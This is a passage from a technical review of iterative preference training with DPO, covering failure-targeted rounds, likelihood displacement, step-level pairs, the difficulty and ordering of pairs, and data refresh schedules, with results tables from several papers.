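5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO and a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen answers. The result enters the next round.

This is less targeted than it sounds, because the evaluator counted 71% of the answers as failures. At least 35,000 of the 42,000 bad cases must have come from Alpaca, since GSM8K supplied only 7,000 prompts. The evaluator also never scores the answers to the retrieved prompts, so the rejected answer in half the pairs may have been good.

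Rao and colleagues ran APT separately for mathematics, programming and following instructions:

| Model and training | GSM8K | HumanEval, pass@10 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, start | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 32.6 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| APT | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B, start | 58.2 | 43.7 | 30.0 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 58.9 | 44.6 | 27.2 |
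| APT | 61.8 | 49.7 | 35.0 |

The supervised runs also trained on errors and retrieved examples, but only imitated the reference answers. General ability held steady, with the average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning going from 59.1 to between 59.3 and 59.4 for Llama, and from 66.4 to between 66.5 and 66.8 for Mistral. On AlpacaEval, a version of Llama trained on Alpaca and GSM8K without the rest of the mixture had scored 34.3, so APT's gain recovered only part of the drop caused by the full mixture.

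Llama made most of its gains in the first round: 4.0 of its eventual 5.1 points on GSM8K, 3.2 of 3.4 on HumanEval, and 4.6 of 5.9 on AlpacaEval. Later rounds still helped, but a team with little computing power would lose few points by stopping after the first.

### Did targeting the failures help?

To test the selection of failures, Rao and colleagues trained Llama on its answers to all prompts, whether good or bad. This version did worse than APT, but it also left out the retrieved prompts. Results from their other experiments help to separate the two changes:

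| Training data | Rounds | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, nothing retrieved | Several | 35.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Bad cases only | One | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Bad cases and similar prompts | One | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| Bad cases and similar prompts (APT) | Several | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |

Training on bad cases alone gave almost the same scores as training on everything. The largest difference was 0.4 points, and a GSM8K score has a sampling error of more than a point. Selecting bad cases saved effort, since one round on fewer prompts matched several rounds on all of them. But this comparison isn't good evidence that selecting them leads to a better model.

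Retrieval contributed more, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on HumanEval. The retrieved prompts may have helped because they resembled the failures, or because they brought in new problems with good answers. A run with prompts drawn at random from the same pool would distinguish these explanations. On GSM8K, a cruder search that ignored topics and used one average for all the bad cases also reached 38.1, so close matching did not matter there. Retrieving two or three times as many prompts lowered the scores.

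Rao and colleagues report that selecting low-scoring answers for training worked better than training on answers of every score, but the result depended on the quality of the judge. When Llama scored its own answers, it reached 34.8 on GSM8K, 26.0 on HumanEval and 18.7 on AlpacaEval, all lower than with no selection. A team without a reliable evaluator may therefore do better to train on all the answers.

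### The DPO gradient weight

It would be convenient if DPO concentrated on failures by itself. Its gradient shows why it does not. For one pair, let

$$s = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)$$

where $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss. The loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-\sigma(-s)$. The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's probabilities contribute to the gradient of $s$. The chain rule then gives

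$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-s) \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and $\sigma(-s)$ is the pair's weight. If a team resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of a round, both values of $\rho$ are 1, so $s$ is 0 and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5.

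DPO gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5, whether the policy considers the rejected answer a million times more likely than the chosen one or a million times less likely. This is because the weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which answer the policy gives more often. As training proceeds, the weight falls to 0.1 for a pair whose implied preference has reached 90%, and rises above 0.5 for a pair on which the policy has moved the wrong way. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that have been slow to change during the round, which may not be the ones the model got wrong at the start.

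If 100 of 1,000 pairs concern a particular failure, they have 10% of the total weight when the round begins. Some pairs will still produce larger updates because the size of the bracket varies with the answers' length and wording, but that size doesn't measure how badly the model fails. After a reset, the team has to target failures through the data, by choosing which prompts to include, which answers to pair and how many pairs to make for each failure.

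### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training halves the probability of the chosen answer but cuts that of the rejected answer to a hundredth, the loss drops to 0.52. This is lower than the 0.63 in the earlier example, where the chosen answer became twice as likely. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which ones.

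A short calculation shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. With the weight at 0.5, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by about

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{2} \big( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \big)$$

The first term comes from raising the chosen answer's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. If the answers have little in common, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is close to zero and the chosen answer becomes more likely. If they are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The chosen answer becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert / \lVert g_l \rVert$. For example, if $g_l$ is 1.25 times as long as $g_w$, the chosen answer loses probability at any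 cosine above 0.8.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs that often contained two refusals, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They could predict which pairs would cause displacement using a score of the same form as the expression above, with the model's internal representations of the answers in place of the gradients. Removing the pairs with the greatest overlap reduced the problem.

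Targeted rounds are exposed to this effect because two answers from the same model often share their style and most of their reasoning. A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} \right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, and Cho and colleagues copied this setting. Without the extra term, the chosen answer starts to lose probability when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer of 200 tokens, the extra term initially raises this threshold to only $1.1 \lVert g_w \rVert^2$. But as the model learns the pair, the DPO weight shrinks and the extra term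 does not, so the threshold rises. Once the weight falls to 0.1, the threshold is $1.5 \lVert g_w \rVert^2$.

The loss term makes the model imitate the chosen answers. In the first round of Pang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. APT's version had a smaller effect, raising the GSM8K score from 36.5 to 38.1. The term is safest when a checker has confirmed that the chosen answers are right, because if the chosen answer is only the better of two poor ones, the model becomes more likely to give a poor answer.

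### Pairs that isolate the first wrong step

A rejected solution usually contains some correct steps. Suppose the task is to add the odd numbers in even positions of the list 5, 8, 7, 1, counting positions from zero. A model correctly finds 5 and 7 in the even positions, notes that both are odd, and then adds them to get 13. If the whole solution is used as the rejected answer, DPO also lowers the probability of the two correct steps, unless the chosen solution contains the same steps and offsets the effect.

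*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) moves the correct steps into the prompt, so the pair contains only the next step, with "5 + 7 = 12" as the chosen step and "5 + 7 = 13" as the rejected one. The researchers collect wrong solutions and have GPT-4 or a person locate the first error. The model being trained then generates several continuations from the last correct step. The researchers use the first step of a continuation that reaches the right final answer as the chosen step. The model's own corrections worked better than corrections by people or GPT-4, to which the model assigned lower probability. Training on about 10,000 of these pairs raised the MATH accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points.

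Finding the first error takes a lot of work, and a solution may not have a clear one. Jiao and colleagues avoid the search by cutting solutions short and having the current policy complete each fragment several times. A fragment's score is the average result of its completions, and a fragment becomes the chosen answer if its score is higher than another's by a large enough margin. These scores are noisy when there are few completions. If two fragments each lead to success half the time and the policy completes each of them eight times, their scores will differ by at least 0.25 in 45% of cases. The margin therefore has to be wide or the number of completions large. Another successor, *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), trains a reward model to score every step and uses the scores to weight the steps in the loss, so it does not depend on finding a single error.

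Displacement can still occur with step-level pairs. The two sums in the example differ by one digit, so the probability of the chosen step is still worth tracking during training.

### Writing pairs from a diagnosis

Besides locating the wrong step in a solution, a team may want to identify the kind of mistake and produce more examples of it. *LegalDrill* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) does this for legal questions with yes-or-no answers. The students are Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model acts as both auditor and teacher.

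In each round, the student answers a set of questions and explains its reasoning. The auditor compares each answer with the correct verdict, identifies the error and writes an instruction for reproducing it in any context. For example, an instruction might be to find a condition that limits a right and then treat the right as absolute. The instructions go into a bank, and the method draws several at random for every training question. The teacher writes a rejected answer that makes the specified mistake, then sees this answer and writes a correct one.

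Random recombination turns a few errors into many pairs, but some pairs may contain a mistake that the student would never make on that question. The method prompts the student to judge whether each answer is correct, subtracts its confidence in the chosen answer from its confidence in the rejected one, and keeps the pair only if the difference exceeds a threshold. This removes pairs that the student already judges correctly, but the student may miss a mistake in an answer it is given that it would not make in its own.

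The table gives results for the larger student with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the teacher. A response counted as soundly reasoned only if another model found no legal error in it.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Teacher's accuracy | Sound reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% | 96% | 98% | 70% to 89% |
| Contract clauses | 87% | 93% | 96% | 81% to 83% |
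| Tax rules | 66% | 73% | 86% | 37% to 42% |
| Privacy policies | 47% | 85% | 83% | 30% to 59% |

On tax rules and privacy policies, the judge still marked the reasoning behind many correct verdicts as faulty. The choice of teacher also had a large effect. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student reached only 60% on privacy policies, where GPT-4o itself scored 67%. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, and 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were usually enough.

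The teacher's corrections can contain errors. In one example published by Li and colleagues, the question is whether a privacy policy describes third parties collecting a device's network address. The chosen answer refers to a restriction on precise location data that is not in the clause it quotes. The restriction appears in the auditor's instruction, which came from a different case. The final verdict was correct, so checking only the verdict would not have caught the mistake.

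LegalDrill's experiments show that adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy, but they do not isolate the value of the diagnosis. A direct test would have the same teacher write good and bad answers to the same number of questions, without any information about the student's errors.

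## How hard the pairs should be, and in what order

The pairs built from a failure set vary widely in difficulty, so a team has to decide which to use and in what order. Some researchers start with easy pairs and work up to hard ones. Others discard the hard ones and report better models. They disagree partly because "hard" has at least three meanings in this work.

### Three measures of difficulty

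In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure a prompt's difficulty by sampling ten answers to it, scoring them with a reward model and taking the mean. They treat prompts with lower mean scores as harder.

A pair is close when the judge gives its two answers similar scores. Close pairs can come from easy or hard prompts.

A pair can also be slow to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, record the training step after which DPO's implicit reward keeps the chosen answer ahead by more than 0.4, which implies about a 60% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. Finding that step requires testing the model after every update, so in practice they use validation loss instead. They train a model on half of the dataset, compute the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and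 average over three random splits. The two measures ranked pairs very similarly for each of four models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

| Measure | Applies to | Possible reasons for a "hard" result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | The prompt | The model answers badly, or the reward model gives low scores to prompts of this type |
| Score gap | The two answers | The answers are equally good, or the judge cannot tell which is better |
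| Validation loss | The pair, given the rest of the dataset | The pair requires a skill the model lacks, or its label conflicts with the other labels |

Two pairs published by Gao and colleagues show how far the measures of difficulty can diverge. One prompt asks the model to put spaces between words that have run together, and the other asks it to punctuate a short travel headline. A model with 7 billion parameters should manage both, so by mean reward both prompts would probably count as easy. Yet the first pair has one of the three lowest validation losses in a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and the second has one of the three highest. In the first pair, the chosen answer does the task, while the rejected one rambles and includes giggling. In the second, the rejected answer is the punctuated headline, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast. That label contradicts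 the preference for plain answers that the model had learned from the other pairs.

In a third pair, near the 60th percentile of validation loss, the task is to add an 8-digit number and a 15-digit number. The chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, so an automatic checker would score them as far apart as possible. Yet the pair has a higher validation loss than the pair about spaces. Across the dataset, Gao and colleagues found that score gaps from a reward model and from GPT-4 overlapped heavily between pairs with low, medium and high validation loss.

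### Easy-to-hard ordering in Curri-DPO

Curri-DPO, described earlier, starts by pairing the best answer with the worst (R1 with R4) and moves towards closer pairs. Pattnaik and colleagues tested it with 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback on a version of Zephyr-7B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. In the MT-Bench column, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. The other columns show win rates against the starting model.

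| Pairs and order | Reference model | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R4 only | Fixed | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Three pairs, no ordering | Fixed | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Three pairs, easy to hard, one run | Fixed | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Three pairs, easy to hard, three stages | Fixed | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Three pairs, easy to hard, three stages | Updated after each stage | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

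The full method in the last row did best on three of the four tests. On Vicuna, the single widest pair did better, but that test has only 80 questions, so the difference amounts to two of them.

Ordering the pairs in a single run with a fixed reference model lowered all three win rates compared with no ordering. Most of the improvement came when the researchers also updated the reference model. None of these runs combined updates with unordered pairs, so we can't tell from the table whether the order mattered once the reference model was being updated.

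There are two reasons to expect that updating the reference model between stages helps in any order. First, it restores weight to later pairs, since R1 is the chosen answer in every stage. Suppose the first stage raises $\beta \log \rho(R_1)$ to 1 and leaves R3 unchanged. With a fixed reference model, the R1–R3 pair enters the second stage with a DPO weight of $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27. Updating the reference model resets that weight to 0.5. Second, an update lets the policy move further from the original model, because the loss then measures movement from the updated reference.

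However, when Pattnaik and colleagues ordered the pairs by the model's own log-probabilities instead of GPT-4's scores, updating the reference model raised the three win rates but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01.

Image generation has a similar method with a confusingly similar name, Curriculum-DPO (Croitoru et al., 2024), which orders pairs of images by the gap between their reward model scores.

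### Two kinds of difficulty at once

Ordering by score gap treats a subtle preference about a simple request the same as one about a mathematical proof. *2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) adds prompt difficulty as a second dimension. The starting model writes ten answers to each prompt, and a separate language model computes each answer's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its wording is. The standard deviation of the ten perplexities is the prompt's complexity. Unlike mean reward, this measure would make a prompt look simple if the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

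The method divides the pairs into thirds by prompt complexity and into thirds by score gap, which gives nine cells. The most successful order on UltraFeedback adds the two difficulty ranks, starts with the lowest total, and breaks ties in favour of the wider gap:

| | Wide gap | Medium gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 1st | 3rd | 6th |
| Medium prompt | 2nd | 5th | 8th |
| Complex prompt | 4th | 7th | 9th |

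At the start of each cell, training mixes in some pairs from the previous one. The reference model does not change on a fixed schedule. Every 50 steps, the method estimates how far the policy has moved and replaces the reference model with the current policy if

$$\hat{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) > 0.05$$

This is a low threshold. It averages 0.00025 per token over a 200-token answer, so the reference model probably follows the policy closely.

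| Version, on Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 7.71 |
| Reference model updated after every cell | 7.62 |
| Ordered by score gap only | 7.45 |
| Fixed reference model | 7.40 |
| Ordered by prompt complexity only | 7.25 |
| No ordering | 6.91 |

Keeping the reference model fixed lowered the score by 0.31 points, slightly more than removing prompt complexity from the ordering did. But even with a fixed reference model, ordering appears to add half a point over no ordering, compared with 0.03 in Pattnaik and colleagues' three-stage experiment.

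The idea of two dimensions is sensible, but Li and Zhang's evidence for it is weak. For the R1–R4 run, they report the same MT-Bench and UltraFeedback results as Pattnaik and colleagues, but 83.5% on Vicuna instead of 93.2%, and 78.4% on WizardLM instead of 83.4%. Against the older Vicuna figure, the new method's 92.1% would be slightly worse than plain DPO. Li and Zhang also describe two different measures of prompt complexity and label some of their reasoning scores as hypothesised.

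### A different loss for close pairs

Even if a close pair gives little evidence of which answer is better, its chosen answer may still be worth imitating. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, MixDPO, on this idea. MixDPO sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two answers' ratings and applies DPO from the widest gap downwards. For the last 7,387 pairs, whose gaps are below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer alone.

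The results below are for Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, ordinary | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| MixDPO, switch below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, switch below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% | – |
| MixDPO, switch below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |

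MixDPO was well ahead on AlpacaEval but behind on Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts. On Mistral-7B, it scored 7.7% on AlpacaEval after length correction, compared with 5.1% for DPO, and the two roughly tied on Arena-Hard.

The method is also very sensitive to which pairs get the supervised loss. When the switch covered about half the dataset, the length-controlled win rate fell back almost to its starting value. In another test, the researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs for the next closest tenth, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO. Neighbouring tenths of a noisy ranking should not differ so much, so some of the original gain may be luck.

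### Selective DPO and the case for dropping pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that some pairs exceed a model's capacity and that training on them makes the model worse. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks all pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on that half from easy to hard.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, ordinary | Arena-Hard |
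|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Removing the hard pairs produced most of the gain. Training on the easy pairs in shuffled order gave similar results to training on them in order. When the researchers trained on the whole dataset from easy to hard, performance rose and then fell once they reached the hard pairs.

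The decline may come from wrong labels on the hard pairs. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, and the decline remained. This shows that most of those labels were right, but a substantial minority could have been wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. The decline was also steeper on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the smaller, cleaner dataset.

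The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the smaller dataset. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. The larger models could use more of the hard pairs, as expected from the capacity argument.

Dropping the difficult pairs lowered some models' mathematics scores. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: the filter removes many mathematical examples, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic scoring did not recognise. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. None of the other three models had a comparable drop, though Llama-3-8B scored 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

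The MixDPO experiments did not fully reproduce the improvement in conversation either. Selective DPO scored slightly below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, at 8.9% against 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 3.9% against 5.1% for Mistral-7B, but its ordinary win rate for Llama was much higher, at 30.4% against 16.8%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer answers.

### What the hardest prompts contribute

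Selective DPO removes pairs, whereas Xiao and colleagues remove whole prompts. They took about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five answers to each from the current model, and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. They then trained one model on the hardest quarter of the prompts and three others on equally large random samples from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

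| Model | Start | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average | Gain from hard prompts as a share of the gain from easier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 96% |

The hardest prompts improved all three models. They were about half as useful as easier prompts for Tulu, and almost as useful for Llama.

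Xiao and colleagues then tried several ways to get more out of the full set of prompts with Tulu:

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| All prompts, random order | 34.4% |
| All prompts, easy to hard | 33.8% |
| Best of 20 answers as the chosen answer for the hardest 20% | 33.6% |
| Chosen answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the hardest 20% | 34.4% |
| Chosen answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the hardest 40% | 26.1% |
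| A random 30% of prompts removed | 33.5% |
| The hardest 30% of prompts removed | 36.9% |

Removing the hardest prompts was the only change that helped. It also helped with two other reward models, and removing the hardest half raised Mistral's win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%.

But the gain of 2.5 points for Tulu is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried removing between 10% and 50% of the hardest prompts, and 30% gave the best result on AlpacaEval, the same test that supplies the figures in the table. On Arena-Hard, removing the hardest 30% raised the win rate only from 39.2% to 39.8%, within the sampling error. Removing them did no harm on that test and cut training by almost a third.

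The ranking of prompts by difficulty is also uncertain. Two reward models each placed roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter, and more than 9,400 of these were the same, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. That overlap is too large to be pure noise, but both models might give low scores to the same types of prompt.

### Why the results differ

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT have the same number of parameters and come from the same base model, but only the Llama model had already gone through preference training. What Xiao and colleagues call capacity must therefore include what a model has already learned. The Qwen experiment supports an effect of size as well, but earlier training matters more for a team working in rounds. A prompt that teaches the model little in the first round may be useful in the third, so dropping it early should not be permanent.

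A noisy judge mislabels more pairs when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose the judge's score for each answer contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then prefers the worse answer about 2% of the time if the true qualities differ by 3, and 36% of the time if they differ by 0.5. Out of 100 labels at the smaller difference, the 36 wrong ones roughly cancel 36 of the right ones, so the model benefits from only 28. If the answers are equally good, the model has nothing to learn from the label. Pang and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 pairs of answers with identical ratings, and one model got slightly worse while the other got slightly better.

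Label noise seems a more likely cause of the harm from close pairs than likelihood displacement, which is their explanation. In likelihood displacement, the chosen answer also loses probability. Their own results suggest that this is not the main cause. Filtering out the pairs whose two answers overlapped most, which are the most prone to displacement, gave a win rate of at most 8.1%, below DPO's 9.4%. In their data, pairs with similar scores also tended to be further apart in meaning, according to an embedding model. Label noise can cause harm even when the two answers overlap little.

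Curri-DPO uses the same prompts in every stage and only makes the answers in each pair closer in quality. In Xiao and colleagues' ordering, every pair is the best answer against the worst, and only the prompts get harder. Updating the reference model produced most of Curri-DPO's gain, and Xiao and colleagues describe no such updates. The failure of their ordering therefore does not contradict Curri-DPO's success, and both results are consistent with order having little effect by itself.

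If all five samples for a hard prompt are bad, the chosen answer is only the least bad, and the reward model may have picked it for a superficial reason. A better answer should then help, but Xiao and colleagues tried drawing twenty samples and using answers from Llama-3-70B, and neither worked. Twenty samples may still be too few for a prompt that the model almost never answers well. The Llama-3-70B answers should have been better, but because they came from another model, they may have been easy to distinguish by style alone. When they were used for the hardest 40% of prompts, the trained model's answers became about a quarter longer and its length-controlled win rate fell sharply. These experiments leave open whether a verified answer close to the model's own style would make hard prompts useful. Step-DPO, which uses the model's own corrections, is evidence that it can in mathematics.

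### Failures and the hardest prompts

The evidence does not support giving the most training to the prompts with the worst results, even in a round that targets failures. A failure set includes many prompts that the model sometimes gets right. Selecting the prompts with the lowest mean reward instead gives a larger share of prompts for which every answer is bad.

For the Codex problems described earlier, five samples have a 61% chance of including both a right and a wrong program on the sum problem, but only a 2.5% chance on the decoding problem. A team that ranked the two by average result would put decoding first, and would then usually have to train on a preference between two wrong programs.

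The eva experiments also support this, since favouring prompts with a large reward gap worked better than favouring prompts with a low mean reward.

Still, none of this shows that a team should drop hard prompts, because Xiao and colleagues measured success on general tests of conversation and did not report whether the model improved on the kind of prompt they removed. A team that needs to fix a particular weakness in mathematics might accept a small loss on AlpacaEval, and the GSM8K results for Selective DPO show how much a filter can hurt performance in an area it happens to remove.

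### A rule for choosing pairs

The following rule is a judgement based on this evidence. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. If an automatic checker exists, select prompts for which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer, and ignore other measures of difficulty. For a prompt with only wrong answers, add a verified solution, preferably one the model reached with help, or save the prompt for the next round.
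2. If the judge is a reward model or another language model, pair the best answer with the worst. Have the judge score a sample of answers again with the order or wording of its instructions changed, and drop pairs whose gap is no larger than the typical change in score. Use their chosen answers for supervised training only if those answers are good in their own right.
3. If the model has had little preference training, try a run without the hardest 20% to 30% of prompts, and compare it with a run that leaves out the same number at random. Test both on the types of prompt that the filter removed. For a model that has already had extensive preference training, keep the hard prompts unless this comparison shows a clear benefit from dropping them.
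4. Decide on the order last. Easy-to-hard ordering costs almost nothing once the scores exist, but the comparison run should use the same pairs in random order and update its reference model at the same points.

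## How often to regenerate the data, and what to keep between rounds

Once a team has chosen its pairs, it has to decide how long to train on them before sampling new answers. At one extreme, the team samples once and trains on a fixed dataset. At the other, it samples new answers before every update, which researchers call online training. APT and Arena Learning fall in between, with a few large rounds. When a round ends, the team also has to choose which old data to keep, which weights to start from and whether to replace the reference model.

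### From one dataset to new samples at every step

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several points along this range in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes, when the current model replaces the one generating answers. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

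For mathematics, each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, as checked against an answer key. For conversation, a reward model scored answers to 1,000 user requests, and the best and worst answers to each request formed a pair.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
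| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and NuminaMath is a large public collection of mathematics problems. The first two score columns give accuracy in per cent. GPT-4o judged the two conversation tests.

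Every schedule with refreshes beat the fixed dataset. On math tasks, refreshing at every update was no better than refreshing every 100 updates. At 64 prompts per update, 100 updates cover up to 6,400 prompts, about the size of a modest round. On conversation tasks, the Arena-Hard score rose as refreshes became more frequent, but with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, the three refreshed DPO runs scored within 1.3 points of each other.

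The conversation runs became too unstable when the researchers refreshed the data only every 100 updates. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, the model would have gone through the same answers about three times before seeing new ones. The mathematics runs had enough prompts for 100 updates without repeats. Repeated passes over the same answers may matter more than the number of updates between refreshes, though the two experiments also used different settings and judges.

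Fresh answers may not account for the whole gain in mathematics, because the other DPO runs also updated their reference model along with the generator, while the fixed-dataset run kept its original one. The conversation results are stronger evidence for fresh answers, since every run there kept the original reference model and online DPO still scored 23 points higher on AlpacaEval than the fixed-dataset run.

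Large rounds also let the team produce all the answers for a round in parallel, because the generator doesn't change between refreshes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that DPO in rounds consistently beat DPO on fixed data, but it proposes a new method for fixed data because repeated generation and labelling cost so much.

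How long answers stay useful also depends on the loss. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGPO, a method designed to learn from answers that an older version of the policy wrote. When Zhang and Zhang increased the number of updates per collection of answers from 8 to 128, GGPO kept its accuracy on mathematics, while GRPO's accuracy fell. At 32 prompts per update, 128 updates cover about 4,100 prompts.

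### Why later samples are more informative

Suppose a model gives each of two good answers to a prompt 1% of the time. Only 0.02% of random pairs of its answers will contain both, so the judge will almost never compare them. If one round of training raises each probability to 20%, 8% of pairs will contain both, and the second round can teach the model which of the two is better.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this argument for a simplified class of policies. They use a number $C$ that grows as the starting policy's answers become less informative about the best policy. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to $\epsilon$ is

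$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{rounds}} \approx C \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The first expression is a worst-case lower bound for any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy. The second applies to DPO with new samples each round. For an error of 0.01, the first expression multiplies $C$ by 10,000 and the second by about 4.6.

The proof for rounds requires every batch to exceed a minimum size, which also grows with $C$, so many tiny rounds may fail where a few large ones succeed. The theory also assumes that the preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. A biased judge breaks that assumption, and more rounds then bring the policy closer to what the judge prefers. Kim and colleagues design a special sampling scheme that needs only two rounds, so even in theory, sampling at every step is not always necessary.

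### Keeping some answers from other models

Fresh answers from the current model don't have to make up the whole dataset. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two models with DPO on the same number of pairs from different sources. The models' own answers came from one round of sampling before training, so the experiment tested the effect of who wrote the answers, not how often they were refreshed. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. HelpSteer2 is another public preference dataset.

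| Source of the answers | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models | 14.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
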